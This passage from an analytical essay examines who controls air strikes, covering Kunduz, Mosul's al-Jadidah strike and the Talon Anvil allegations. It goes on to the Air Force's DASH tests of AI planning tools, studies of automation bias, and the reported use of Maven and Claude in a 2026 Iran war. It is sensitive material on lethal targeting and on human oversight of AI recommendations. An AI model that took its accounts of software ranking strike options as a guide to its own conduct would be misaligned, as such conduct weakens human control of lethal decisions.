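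The investigating generals came from outside Afghanistan, but they reported to Campbell, who had appointed them and whose headquarters was among those they examined. Campbell approved their findings on the attack itself. He rejected several broader findings as unrelated to its immediate cause, and replaced their recommendations with his own. An outside inquiry might have reached the same conclusions about the crew, but a commander in the chain under investigation would not have decided which findings to accept.

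### Would more people watching have helped?

Hickman's team believed that somebody would almost certainly have recognised the hospital if staff at any other headquarters had seen the gunship's video. This is plausible, because several headquarters had the hospital's location on their systems, but an earlier attack gives some reason to doubt it.

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. A drone crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for more than three hours while analysts in Florida watched the same video. A Special Forces commander on the ground, who feared an attack on his team, relied on what the crew told him. The analysts reported seeing children, but the crew doubted this and played it down. The crew also interpreted ordinary behaviour as hostile, and the commander came to believe the vehicles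 carried Taliban fighters. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the attack, blamed the drone crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting and also criticised command posts for failing to question the intelligence.

In Uruzgan the video reached people in several places, and the analysts saw evidence that should have stopped the attack, but it lost force as it was relayed to the crew and then to the commander. Much the same happened to the camera operator's discovery over Kunduz. In both cases the people nearest the evidence had more doubts than the people who approved the strike.

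No AI took part in either decision, and control was already shared among people in different places. At Kunduz, sharing control brought few of the benefits of a second opinion. The controller treated the crew's match as confirmation of the Afghan report, while the crew treated the controller's replies as confirmation of their match. Each seemed to have independent support from the other, but nobody had compared the coordinates of the building on the screen with those of the target or the hospital. Any of several people could have done so in a minute or two, but no one was specifically responsible for it.

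Two disasters are not enough to tell how often shared control prevents mistakes, because calling off a strike rarely leads to a public investigation. The Kunduz ground force had directed 13 other strikes in the preceding days, mostly with the same people and procedures. But the hospital attack shows that an officer's power to refuse a strike is of little use if others don't pass on the facts that would justify refusing.

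## Strike cells in Iraq and Syria, 2014 to 2019

At Kunduz the controller was in the same city as the target but could not see it. In the war against Islamic State (ISIS), which seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, the Americans who cleared an attack often sat in a command post tens or hundreds of kilometres from the battle, which US forces call a strike cell. They watched the target on a screen and spoke to the pilot by radio.

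### What a strike cell does

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force controller who directed strikes for generals, describes these cells in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). A cell brings together drone video, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly troops, and radio links to aircraft and artillery. Its staff must make the same checks as any other targeting team. A senior officer gives the final approval or delegates it to a subordinate commander.

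In Iraq, strike cells operated in Baghdad and Erbil. CENTCOM's *Fires Team brings coalition together for Operation Inherent Resolve* describes how they handled targets that staff had prepared in advance. Specialists briefed the commanding general, and once the general approved a target, a cell took over with a surveillance aircraft. Requests for strikes also came directly from troops under fire.

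A military record published by Airwars (2022), a British group that tracks civilian harm, describes one of these urgent requests in Mosul. Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service, an elite force, reported fire from two buildings. On video, the cell's staff saw two armed men moving down a street about 55 metres from the reported position. They identified the men as lawful targets from their weapons, their movements and their closeness to the gunfire. After the weapon was released, a third man walked into the target area, and all three died. The record lists three enemy dead, with "reasonable certainty" that the third man was also a lawful target, though staff could only have judged this after the release, when he entered the area.

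### A convoy 40 kilometres from friendly troops

Brady, an A-10 pilot, describes a strike from this war that he thinks followed the wrong procedure. An aircrew found an enemy convoy. Ground personnel hundreds of kilometres away told the crew by satellite radio that the strike was approved, and instructed them to attack from the north with single 500-pound bombs, 30 seconds apart. The ground personnel used Type 2 control, so the crew needed clearance for each attack. The nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres to the east.

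Close air support procedures exist to stop aircraft from hitting friendly troops and to fit the attack into the ground commander's plan. Brady argues that when friendly troops are in no danger, the procedures only take decisions away from the crew. If headquarters had treated the attack as interdiction, the crew themselves could have held permission to release weapons. He adds that an artillery crew needs somebody else to supply the target's location, whereas aircrew can find and aim at targets unaided. He blames habit in part, because in his experience controllers and crews went through the whole attack brief by radio even when nothing in a planned mission had changed. He expects this to make American forces too slow against an enemy with a modern army.

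He proposes a moderate change in which controllers would still clear individual attacks near friendly troops. Farther away, a ground commander could either mark a line beyond which interdiction procedures apply, as the Marine Corps does, or use Type 3 control with limits agreed in advance.

Besides friendly fire, there was a risk of hitting civilians. Brady assumes that the convoy was a legitimate target, but with friendly troops 40 kilometres away, nobody is close enough to check. A strike cell might have a report that displaced families were using the same road.

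There were also political reasons for tight control. The US government wanted few of its own soldiers in the fighting. Tritten (2022) reports in *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* that the official cap in Syria was 500, although commanders could exceed it and had about 2,000 soldiers there by the end of the battle for Raqqa in 2017. Iraqi and Syrian partners did most of the fighting on the ground, and a strike cell let an American officer examine their requests before any bombing. At Kunduz, the ground commander had relied on Afghan reports without such a check.

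These are good reasons for somebody outside the cockpit to approve the target, but weaker reasons for clearing every bomb separately, since headquarters can approve a target and leave the release to the crew, as it often does in dynamic targeting. Separate clearances give the staff a chance to stop the strike if a bus joins the convoy, but only if their video is at least as good as the crew's view.

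### Moving approval closer to the battle

Early in the campaign, if a strike might kill civilians, the head of US Central Command in Tampa, Florida, had to decide whether the risk was acceptable. Delegation of this decision began in autumn 2015, after Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced a more aggressive strategy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* explains that the commander of the task force for Iraq and Syria, or his deputy, could then make the decision. Officials did not publicly acknowledge the change until April 2016, as Vanden Brook reported in *Pentagon acknowledges riskier airstrikes, more civilian casualties*.

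A lower-ranking officer could decide on some strikes, depending on how many civilians were at risk. Colonel Steve Warren, the coalition's spokesman, told Military Times (2016) and other outlets that this meant faster strikes, "because we don't have to send requests all the way to Tampa anymore", but not more civilian casualties.

Authority to approve strikes moved down again during the battle for Mosul, which Iraqi forces began in October 2016. A directive of 26 December allowed some coalition troops to call in air strikes without going through a strike cell. The Washington Times (2017) attributed the directive to Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the task force commander. Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, whose battalion was advising the Iraqis, said in an Associated Press report on RallyPoint that requests used to go "through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad". According to Stars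 and Stripes, the directive also let advisers show Iraqi officers more of the drone video, so an Iraqi general could look at a target before asking for a strike.

Official statements conflicted on whether this changed the rules of engagement. The coalition's new spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian, confirmed that commanders had adjusted the rules, while Pentagon officials told Stars and Stripes that the rules had not changed. Both could be true if the test for a lawful target stayed the same but a different officer now applied it.

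As a step towards handing the process to Iraq, the coalition started a programme in September 2025 to certify Iraqi forces to run strikes themselves (Mott, 2025, *Strike Cell Certification Program Kickoff*).

### Two snipers in al-Jadidah

The most notorious strike of the Mosul battle did go through a strike cell. The official account comes from the American general who investigated it, Isler (2017), in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*. On the morning of 17 March 2017, soldiers of the Counter Terrorism Service began to advance into a part of the al-Jadidah district that 35 to 40 ISIS fighters held. Two snipers on the second storey of a building opened fire on them. The request and approval went as follows:

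1. Iraqi observers asked for a coalition strike on the snipers' position.
2. Their battalion and brigade commanders approved the request.
3. An Iraqi forward air controller planned the strike with coalition advisers.
4. Staff at the strike cell in Erbil reviewed intelligence on the enemy, past reports of where civilians were living, and the distance to friendly troops.
5. Weapons specialists compared the available bombs and fuses.
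6. The coalition officer with engagement authority, who commanded the cell, identified the snipers, found that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, chose the weapon and approved the strike.
7. At 08:24 an aircraft dropped one bomb, and the Iraqi observers reported that it had destroyed the position.

The bomb was a GBU-38, a 500-pound satellite-guided weapon with about 87 kilograms of explosive. Its steel case could pierce the roof, and a delayed fuse was meant to confine the blast to the second storey. Engineers later calculated that the bomb should have damaged no more than 16 to 20% of the building, but most of it collapsed. The two snipers died, along with 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four more next door.

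Isler attributes the collapse to explosives that ISIS had stored at the back of the second storey, which had more than four times the explosive weight of the bomb. His team found residues that a GBU-38 would not leave, and a crater some way from where the bomb had entered. This is good evidence of a second explosion. Some officials also suggested that ISIS had rigged the building and used the snipers to provoke a strike, according to an agency report in Pulse Nigeria. ISIS fighters knew that families were inside and had warned a neighbour to leave by that morning, which is consistent with a trap but doesn't prove one.

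Nobody who approved the strike knew about the explosives or the civilians. After ISIS forced families out of their homes, a well-known resident had invited them to shelter in his house, and between 101 and 137 people accepted. The Iraqi soldiers had watched the sector for three days with a direct view of the building, and the coalition had surveillance aircraft, but neither the soldiers nor the coalition saw the families enter.

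Isler concluded that the officer in Erbil "could not have predicted" that civilians were there, but the evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the officer did not know. The coalition had seen ISIS evicting families, which could have meant that the district was emptying or people were crowding into the remaining houses. ISIS had also knocked holes through walls so its fighters could move between buildings unseen. Observers could have missed families in the same way, so three days without a sighting were weak evidence that the building was empty.

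### The disputed death toll

A coalition file on the incident, also published by Airwars (2022), records several estimates that differ from the investigation's:

| Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|
| **Iraqi military** | 61, for which it blamed ISIS |
| **Coalition investigation** | 105 civilians, with up to 36 more people unaccounted for |
| **Iraqi civil defence workers at the scene** | At least 137 bodies |
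| **Local residents and press** | 230 to 520 |

If the 36 missing people died in the building, the coalition's total would be 141, which is closer to the civil defence workers' count. The higher estimates are much harder to reconcile with the number of people Isler believed were there.

WGBH (2017) reported that rights groups accused the coalition of taking inadequate precautions. Outsiders can't easily test this accusation because, as Task & Purpose noted, the full investigation is classified. The published summary omits how long the cell took to decide and which other weapons it considered. It also places the snipers in the southwest corner of the building but the bomb's entry point in the northern part of the roof, without explaining the difference.

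### Did delegation or self-defence claims cost more lives?

The Al-Jadidah strike is weak evidence that delegating strike approval is dangerous. Two Iraqi commanders, coalition advisers and a fully staffed strike cell all considered the request. A general in Baghdad or Tampa would probably have approved it too, because he would have seen the same reports, which showed two snipers and no civilians. More time might have helped if someone had used it to look for families, but the snipers were shooting at soldiers.

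In December 2017, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a review that, according to the Department of Defense, covered civilian casualties from American air and artillery strikes in the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa from 2015 to 2017. Confirmed casualties had risen temporarily, The Soufan Center reports, but the reviewers concluded that delegation was not a major factor. Bryant quotes them as writing that it "did not directly cause any increase".

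The word "directly" matters because faster approval can raise the total number of civilian deaths without making any single strike more dangerous. If it lets a force carry out 2,000 strikes in a year instead of 1,000, and every hundred strikes kill two civilians, deaths rise from 20 to 40. The public version of the review is also of little help on Mosul, because the Pentagon blacked out the whole section on urban fighting, according to Just Security. The Nuhanovic Foundation explains that the review found the target identification process sound, but two members of the study group disagreed and considered misidentification a main cause of civilian deaths.

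The basic figures are hard to use because a death rate per "strike" could vary enormously depending on how a strike is defined. According to Airwars, the coalition publicly reported four strikes near Mosul for 17 and 18 March 2017, but Isler counted 81 weapons engagements in support of one Iraqi force on the 17th alone.

There is more evidence against self-defence claims than against delegation. Delegation changes which officer approves an attack, while a self-defence claim can remove much of the checking. As at Kunduz, the self-defence rules could cover partner forces as well as Americans, and an imminent threat was enough to invoke them. Bryant notes that other kinds of strike can take hours, days or weeks to approve.

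American aircraft carried out about 95% of the air strikes at Raqqa. RAND, a research organisation, found that the coalition's partnership with the Syrian Democratic Forces, the Kurdish-led militia that fought on the ground, had probably increased harm to civilians there. One reason, CBS News reported, was that the coalition carried out "self-defense" strikes for the militia on a shortened timeline. Another was that the militia's only training in protecting civilians was an hour on the law of war. With so few American troops on the ground, the people ordering strikes also lacked reliable information about who was a civilian. RAND did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war (Military Times, 2022). The Pentagon accepted that it had probably killed 178 civilians at Raqqa, while outside groups had identified 744, according to Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently's *Civilian Casualties*.

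The most serious allegations concern Talon Anvil, a secret special operations cell that ran a significant part of the air war in Syria. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the cell frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. The newspaper found that sergeants ordered most of its strikes, and that the cell came to label nearly all of them self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting. On 18 March 2019 the cell ordered an attack at Baghuz that killed scores of people in a crowd of mostly women and children. Common Dreams (2021) reported that Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, put the cell's civilian casualty rate at ten times that of operations he had tracked in Afghanistan.

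Bryant wrote his Lieber Institute article to rebut this reporting. He maintains that a senior commander oversaw every cell, that experienced sergeants are experts, and that the rules set no maximum distance for self-defence. In one of his examples, gun trucks closing in on friendly troops are a threat even when they are still miles away. This is a fair reading of the rules, so distance alone did not make the strikes improper. But it does not show that Talon Anvil's targets were like the gun trucks. Another of his examples, an enemy commander coordinating future attacks, is an imminent threat only under a very broad definition of the term.

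Lewis compares one cell's record with operations in a different war, so the comparison is not conclusive. Together with RAND's findings, though, it suggests that skipping checks was a greater danger than moving approval to a lower rank, and that a colonel with a lawyer, an analyst and ten minutes may decide better than a general without them.

### The 2022 reforms and what became of them

In 2022, after critical studies and press investigations, the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. Congress required a permanent Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the Pentagon issued a department-wide instruction in December 2023. The DoD Inspector General (2026) sets out this history. CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in conflict, found that the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 posts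 by late 2024.

Some of the new staff worked as a "red team", whose job is to challenge proposed strikes, a job nobody had at Kunduz. Central Command added red-team analysts, and others who studied civilian life around targets, to the targeting process for its operations against the Houthi movement in Yemen.

In early 2025 the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked senior commanders how far to cut the civilian-protection programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine chose the mildest option, which would have removed 65% of the staff, and two asked for no cuts. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. It had 16 people doing this work and needed at least nine, but was left with one. Across the department, the number of staff doing this work fell from just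 under 200 to about two dozen by the time the United States attacked Iran in February 2026.

Bryant, who had defended the strike cells in 2022, later became the centre's chief of civilian harm assessments. By April 2025 he no longer held that job, and he told The Intercept (2025) that there was "an overt and ongoing effort to completely shut the Center down".

The centre survived with nine people instead of about 40, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) A planned database of civilian harm was dropped. The remaining staff added information about civilians to the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled program that many US headquarters use for targeting, and built an AI assistant to analyse such information. In one exercise, a trial version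 of the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate this information by 97%. The report gives no figure for accuracy, which matters at least as much as speed when the information may determine whether a building looks empty.

The programme had problems before Hegseth arrived. The inspector general found that hiring was slow, oversight was weak, and a steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions. Still, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the others. It then reversed some of that progress and had fully achieved none of the objectives by the September 2025 deadline. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with its own policy, which federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, rejected the recommendation to draw up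 a compliance plan.

The effect of the cuts on civilian deaths is hard to measure. The Pentagon acknowledges that its spring 2025 air campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians, most of them in two strikes, and wounded 243. But the cuts were still under way at the time, and the published figures do not show whether the missing staff would have stopped either strike.

In April 2026 Colby proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders supported this, and at the end of August the Pentagon was still exploring a partial restoration, according to Connecticut Public's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). In September, an international group on protecting civilians, which the United States had helped to found, met at NATO headquarters. No American delegation attended, according to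 *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

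## Experiments with AI recommendations for air battle managers

In a strike cell, staff compare weapons, aircraft and risks, then give an officer a few options. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been testing software that does part of this work for air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat from radar posts, radar aircraft and command centres. The series of tests is called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

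Each round lasts two weeks and takes place in Las Vegas. Companies and a team of military coders build tools for a simulated battle, and the organisers compare the results with those of battle managers working unaided. The organisers belong to the team behind the Air Force's planned Advanced Battle Management System. They have mapped more than 50 decision points in command and control, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, and each round tests one or a few of them:

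| Round | Decision studied | Military participants | Teams building software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2025 (DASH 1)** | Which actions to consider against something on the battlefield | US and Canadian battle managers | Four companies, one military team |
| **July 2025 (DASH 2)** | Which weapon system to use against an identified target | Air Force battle managers | Six companies, one military team |
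| **September 2025 (DASH 3)** | How to combine aircraft, support and timing in a course of action | US, Canadian and British personnel | Six companies, one military team |
| **May 2026 (MASH)** | All three of these decisions in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force personnel | Six companies, one military team |
| **July 2026** | Recommended actions and courses of action | A mixed crew led by a member of the Space Force | Companies and military coders |

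### From possible actions to complete plans

For the missile launcher in the earlier example, the possible actions might include bombing it, jamming its communications, or following it to see where it goes. The DASH 1 software had to work out which actions were "possible, permissible, and desirable". According to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers went through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the software. With the software, their average decision time fell to about a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

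The battle managers always used the software second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it probably doesn't explain a seven-fold gain in speed. The claim about errors is harder to assess because the Air Force did not publish an error rate for either the people or the software.

DASH 2 moved on to the choice of weapon, such as whether to use the F-16s already in the air when a commander wants the launcher destroyed. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The department again described accuracy as on par with that of humans. It also said that 70% of one tool's recommendations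 were valid, and that one change to its algorithm would have raised that share to more than 90%.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force member of the organising team, was more cautious than the official announcement. He told reporters that human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. But he said some of the software's proposals would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a proposal to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The aircraft might be close enough and the warhead the right size, so a battle manager would have to know about both the seeker and the cloud to spot the problem. Claude said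 two weeks was too short to build in all the necessary checks.

### A score of 97% against 48%

DASH 3 produced the most striking figures. A course of action for the launcher would include the route, the timing, and support such as refuelling and jamming. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce options, only 48% of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations, the plausible but false content that language models sometimes produce.

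Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution about the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand and one hour to solve the problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

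The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the human participants as a group. The Air Force did not publish scores for the other tools or the best human crew. The 97% is good evidence that well-prepared software can quickly handle a large, unfamiliar planning problem, but much weaker evidence that the software would beat an experienced crew at planning an ordinary air strike.

The simulation did not fully include weather, which was the source of Claude's example of a bad recommendation. Staff introduced weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The best tool may have learned to avoid weapons whose guidance doesn't work through cloud, but a high score in DASH 3 does not show that it did.

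The participants treated the plans as drafts. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of them "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Somebody still has to find and fix the rest, so the time saved in practice will be smaller than the drop from 19 minutes to one.

### Linking the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three kinds of software in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool listed possible actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third added the support needed to carry them out (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Each simulation used tools from three different teams, connected by government software.

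Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the software they could finish five or six. This is one team's experience after a week of practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said early trends matched the previous rounds but analysis was still under way.

Linking tools also compounds their mistakes. If three linked tools are each right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrects, the chain is right about 91% of the time. At 90% each, it is right about 73% of the time. Battle managers can correct errors between steps, but pausing to do so gives up some of the speed.

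The July 2026 round added mid-scenario changes to the rules of engagement. This is a useful test because software still using the old rules could recommend a forbidden strike. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that organisers measured runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, but gives no scores.

### What counts as a good recommendation

The Air Force has not published its scoring rules for any round. In DASH 1, recommendations had to stay within limits such as the rules of engagement and the time available. Ohlund said that the DASH 3 software accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of aircraft. These criteria mostly test whether a plan could be carried out.

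The experiments don't test whether the target has been identified correctly. The DASH 2 tools started with an identified target and looked for the best way to destroy it. At Kunduz, software of this kind might have correctly reported that the gunship was within range, had enough fuel and carried suitable weapons, even though the target was a hospital.

None of the public accounts include figures on how often a battle manager noticed a wrong target in time to stop an attack. The organisers could measure this by planting a few errors in a scenario, such as a mobile crane labelled as a missile launcher, and recording how many the crews caught, and how quickly, with and without the software. The Air Force's human performance researchers collected data on workload and teamwork, so they may know more than the Air Force has released.

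The results have other limitations. The simulations used unclassified approximations of real networks and weapons data. In DASH 3, the organisers chose the companies whose proposals showed the best understanding of the problem. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the team's framework for producing an executable plan. In MASH, the developers sat directly behind the people using their software, so a confused battle manager could ask them for help. Software that coders wrote in two weeks in 2025 is a poor guide to how accurate later systems will be.

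Even if the software improved, it would still be important to know how people respond to its mistakes. Participants in DASH 3 came to trust the tools more as they used them. This is desirable as long as the tools are reliable enough to justify that trust, but otherwise it is dangerous.

### When people accept a machine's advice

Psychologists call over-reliance on machine advice automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that deserves trust. Either error can kill people if a battle manager approves a strike on a bus because software labelled it a launcher, or dismisses a correct warning that a supposed launcher is a bus.

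In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 young people from nine countries who had some university education and had done the same task in 2022.

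In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Judging by the number of trials, the totals behind these percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task. The rates were then about 8% and 18%, so cadets were still less than half as likely to be misled.

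Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. I think this figure is misleading, because the researchers counted people as following the advice only if they switched their answer, and appear to have included people who were already right. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting the advice. The counts support this reading, since the cadets supposedly rejected correct advice 229 times but can have received it in only about half of their 516 trials, which would mean they ignored it almost nine times out of ten.

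The cadets responded sensibly to information about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, compared with 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Their military education may have helped them respond this way, but the experiment can't show this, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

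Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. In their first experiment, 135 participants watched a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance, when the robot disagreed. The task did not model real military procedure, and participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was random.

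The largest of these studies suggests an aversion to AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real military targeting system. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026).

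This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will automatically approve whatever a machine recommends. But people can be less willing to approve a machine's recommendations without being able to tell good ones from bad ones. The participants may have trusted both the software and the intelligence officers too much. More detail can help by exposing a mistake, but it does harm if it only makes a mistaken recommendation more convincing.

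The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their participants had different evidence available. Kahn and colleagues' participants could look again at the aircraft and the guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory of an image. People probably resist bad advice better when they can check the evidence themselves. Similarly, in the close air support cases, the pilot's right to refuse mattered most when the pilot could see the target.

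Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A battle manager who has seen fifty good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the fifty-first to be wrong. Raising a tool's accuracy from 70% to 97% would prevent many bad recommendations, but it could also make people less likely to catch the rest.

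Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle management programmes, suggests in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that AI should be limited to narrow tasks at first, so that operators can still judge roughly what the answer should look like. DASH 3, by contrast, gave people broad, unfamiliar problems on which more than half of their own plans failed. The software was most impressive on these problems, where its users were probably least able to check it.

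### Who chooses the options

The Air Force wants AI to act as a staff officer that drafts plans and makes recommendations, while human commanders order the use of force, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Ohlund has said the aim is to present the "highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander". For some of the work, he expects people to move from being "in the loop", where they help develop the options, to being "on the loop", where the computer makes, sorts and ranks the recommendations and people "just make some final decisions".

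Suppose the software generates 300 ways of dealing with the launcher and shows the commander the top five, all of which involve bombing it within ten minutes. Waiting until the truck has left the row of houses ranks 40th because the software gives a lot of weight to speed. The commander studies the five carefully, rejects two because of the risk to civilians, and picks the safest of the rest. The commander has made a real decision without ever considering waiting.

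Human staff also leave things out, and a tired duty officer might have forgotten to mention waiting too. Software could find a smaller weapon or a safer direction of attack that the staff had missed, and the DASH results suggest that it can greatly increase the number of options. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes another possible benefit, which is that people freed from technical details could spend more time on questions such as compliance with the law of war.

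Nobody can review options as fast as the software produces them. At 6,000 an hour, a person would have 0.6 seconds for each, so some combination of ranking rules and staff judgement must discard nearly all of them. A commander can ask a duty officer why waiting was not on the list. If a program left it out, the reason may be a weighting that a contractor chose months earlier, and the duty officer may not know about it. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that when military institutions value tempo over deliberation, AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander realises that anyone has made a choice.

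Finding more targets may also make commanders less willing to hold back. Shereshevsky notes that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armed forces have often spared some because they could not find or strike them all. He compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. His argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that a determined army might cause great destruction without AI. Still, a list of 50 targets a day encourages a commander to consider which to strike first, when it may be better to consider whether to strike them at all.

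In these experiments, the commander keeps the authority to approve a strike, but software replaces staff officers in choosing which options the commander sees. Part of the decision therefore passes to the people who write the ranking rules, supply the data and decide how many options the screen shows. They do this work before the battle, without knowing which targets will appear or where.

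## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. They killed about 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using the Maven Smart System to help choose targets. It does much of what the experimental tools in Las Vegas did in simulations. Officials, companies and critics disagree about how much the software contributed to the deaths, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

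### From sensor data to an order to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the software company Palantir developed it into a much broader system, which now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence into a single picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for this work. With Maven, they can identify a target and choose the forces to attack it by clicking on a screen.

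For the missile launcher in the earlier example, the work might be divided as follows. The middle column is based on Stanley's and Klare's descriptions, and the right-hand column on US targeting doctrine:

| Step | What the software does | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Marks a long, eight-wheeled vehicle on an image and links it to radio signals from the same place | Whether it really is a launcher |
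| **Nomination** | Puts the launcher on a list of proposed targets and ranks it | Whether an attack would be lawful and useful |
| **Weapon pairing** | Finds the unit best placed to attack, and suggests a weapon and a direction of attack | Which option to use, if any |
| **Approval** | Passes the proposal up the chain of command | Whether to strike |
| **Assessment** | Reviews damage reports and produces a new target list | Whether to attack again |

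Putting all of this in one system saves time, but the analyst, the weapons specialist and the approving officer can all miss a mistake in the shared record.

According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Later versions may be much better. The figures have little bearing on the Minab strike, because the building was already in a military database and the problem was how it was labeled there.

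### What the language model does

In late 2024 the military connected Maven to Claude, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language) made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

Accounts of Claude's part in choosing targets differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. US forces struck about the same number that day, so some reports may have confused targets suggested with targets hit.

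Part of the disagreement is about what counts as creating a target. If an officer asks a model for the 50 most important naval sites in a database of 5,000 Iranian military sites, the model has not created any targets, because all 50 were already in the database. But it has strongly influenced which sites the officer will consider. The military has not published what its staff asked Claude to do or the lists Claude produced, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude influenced the selection of the school in this way.

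### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

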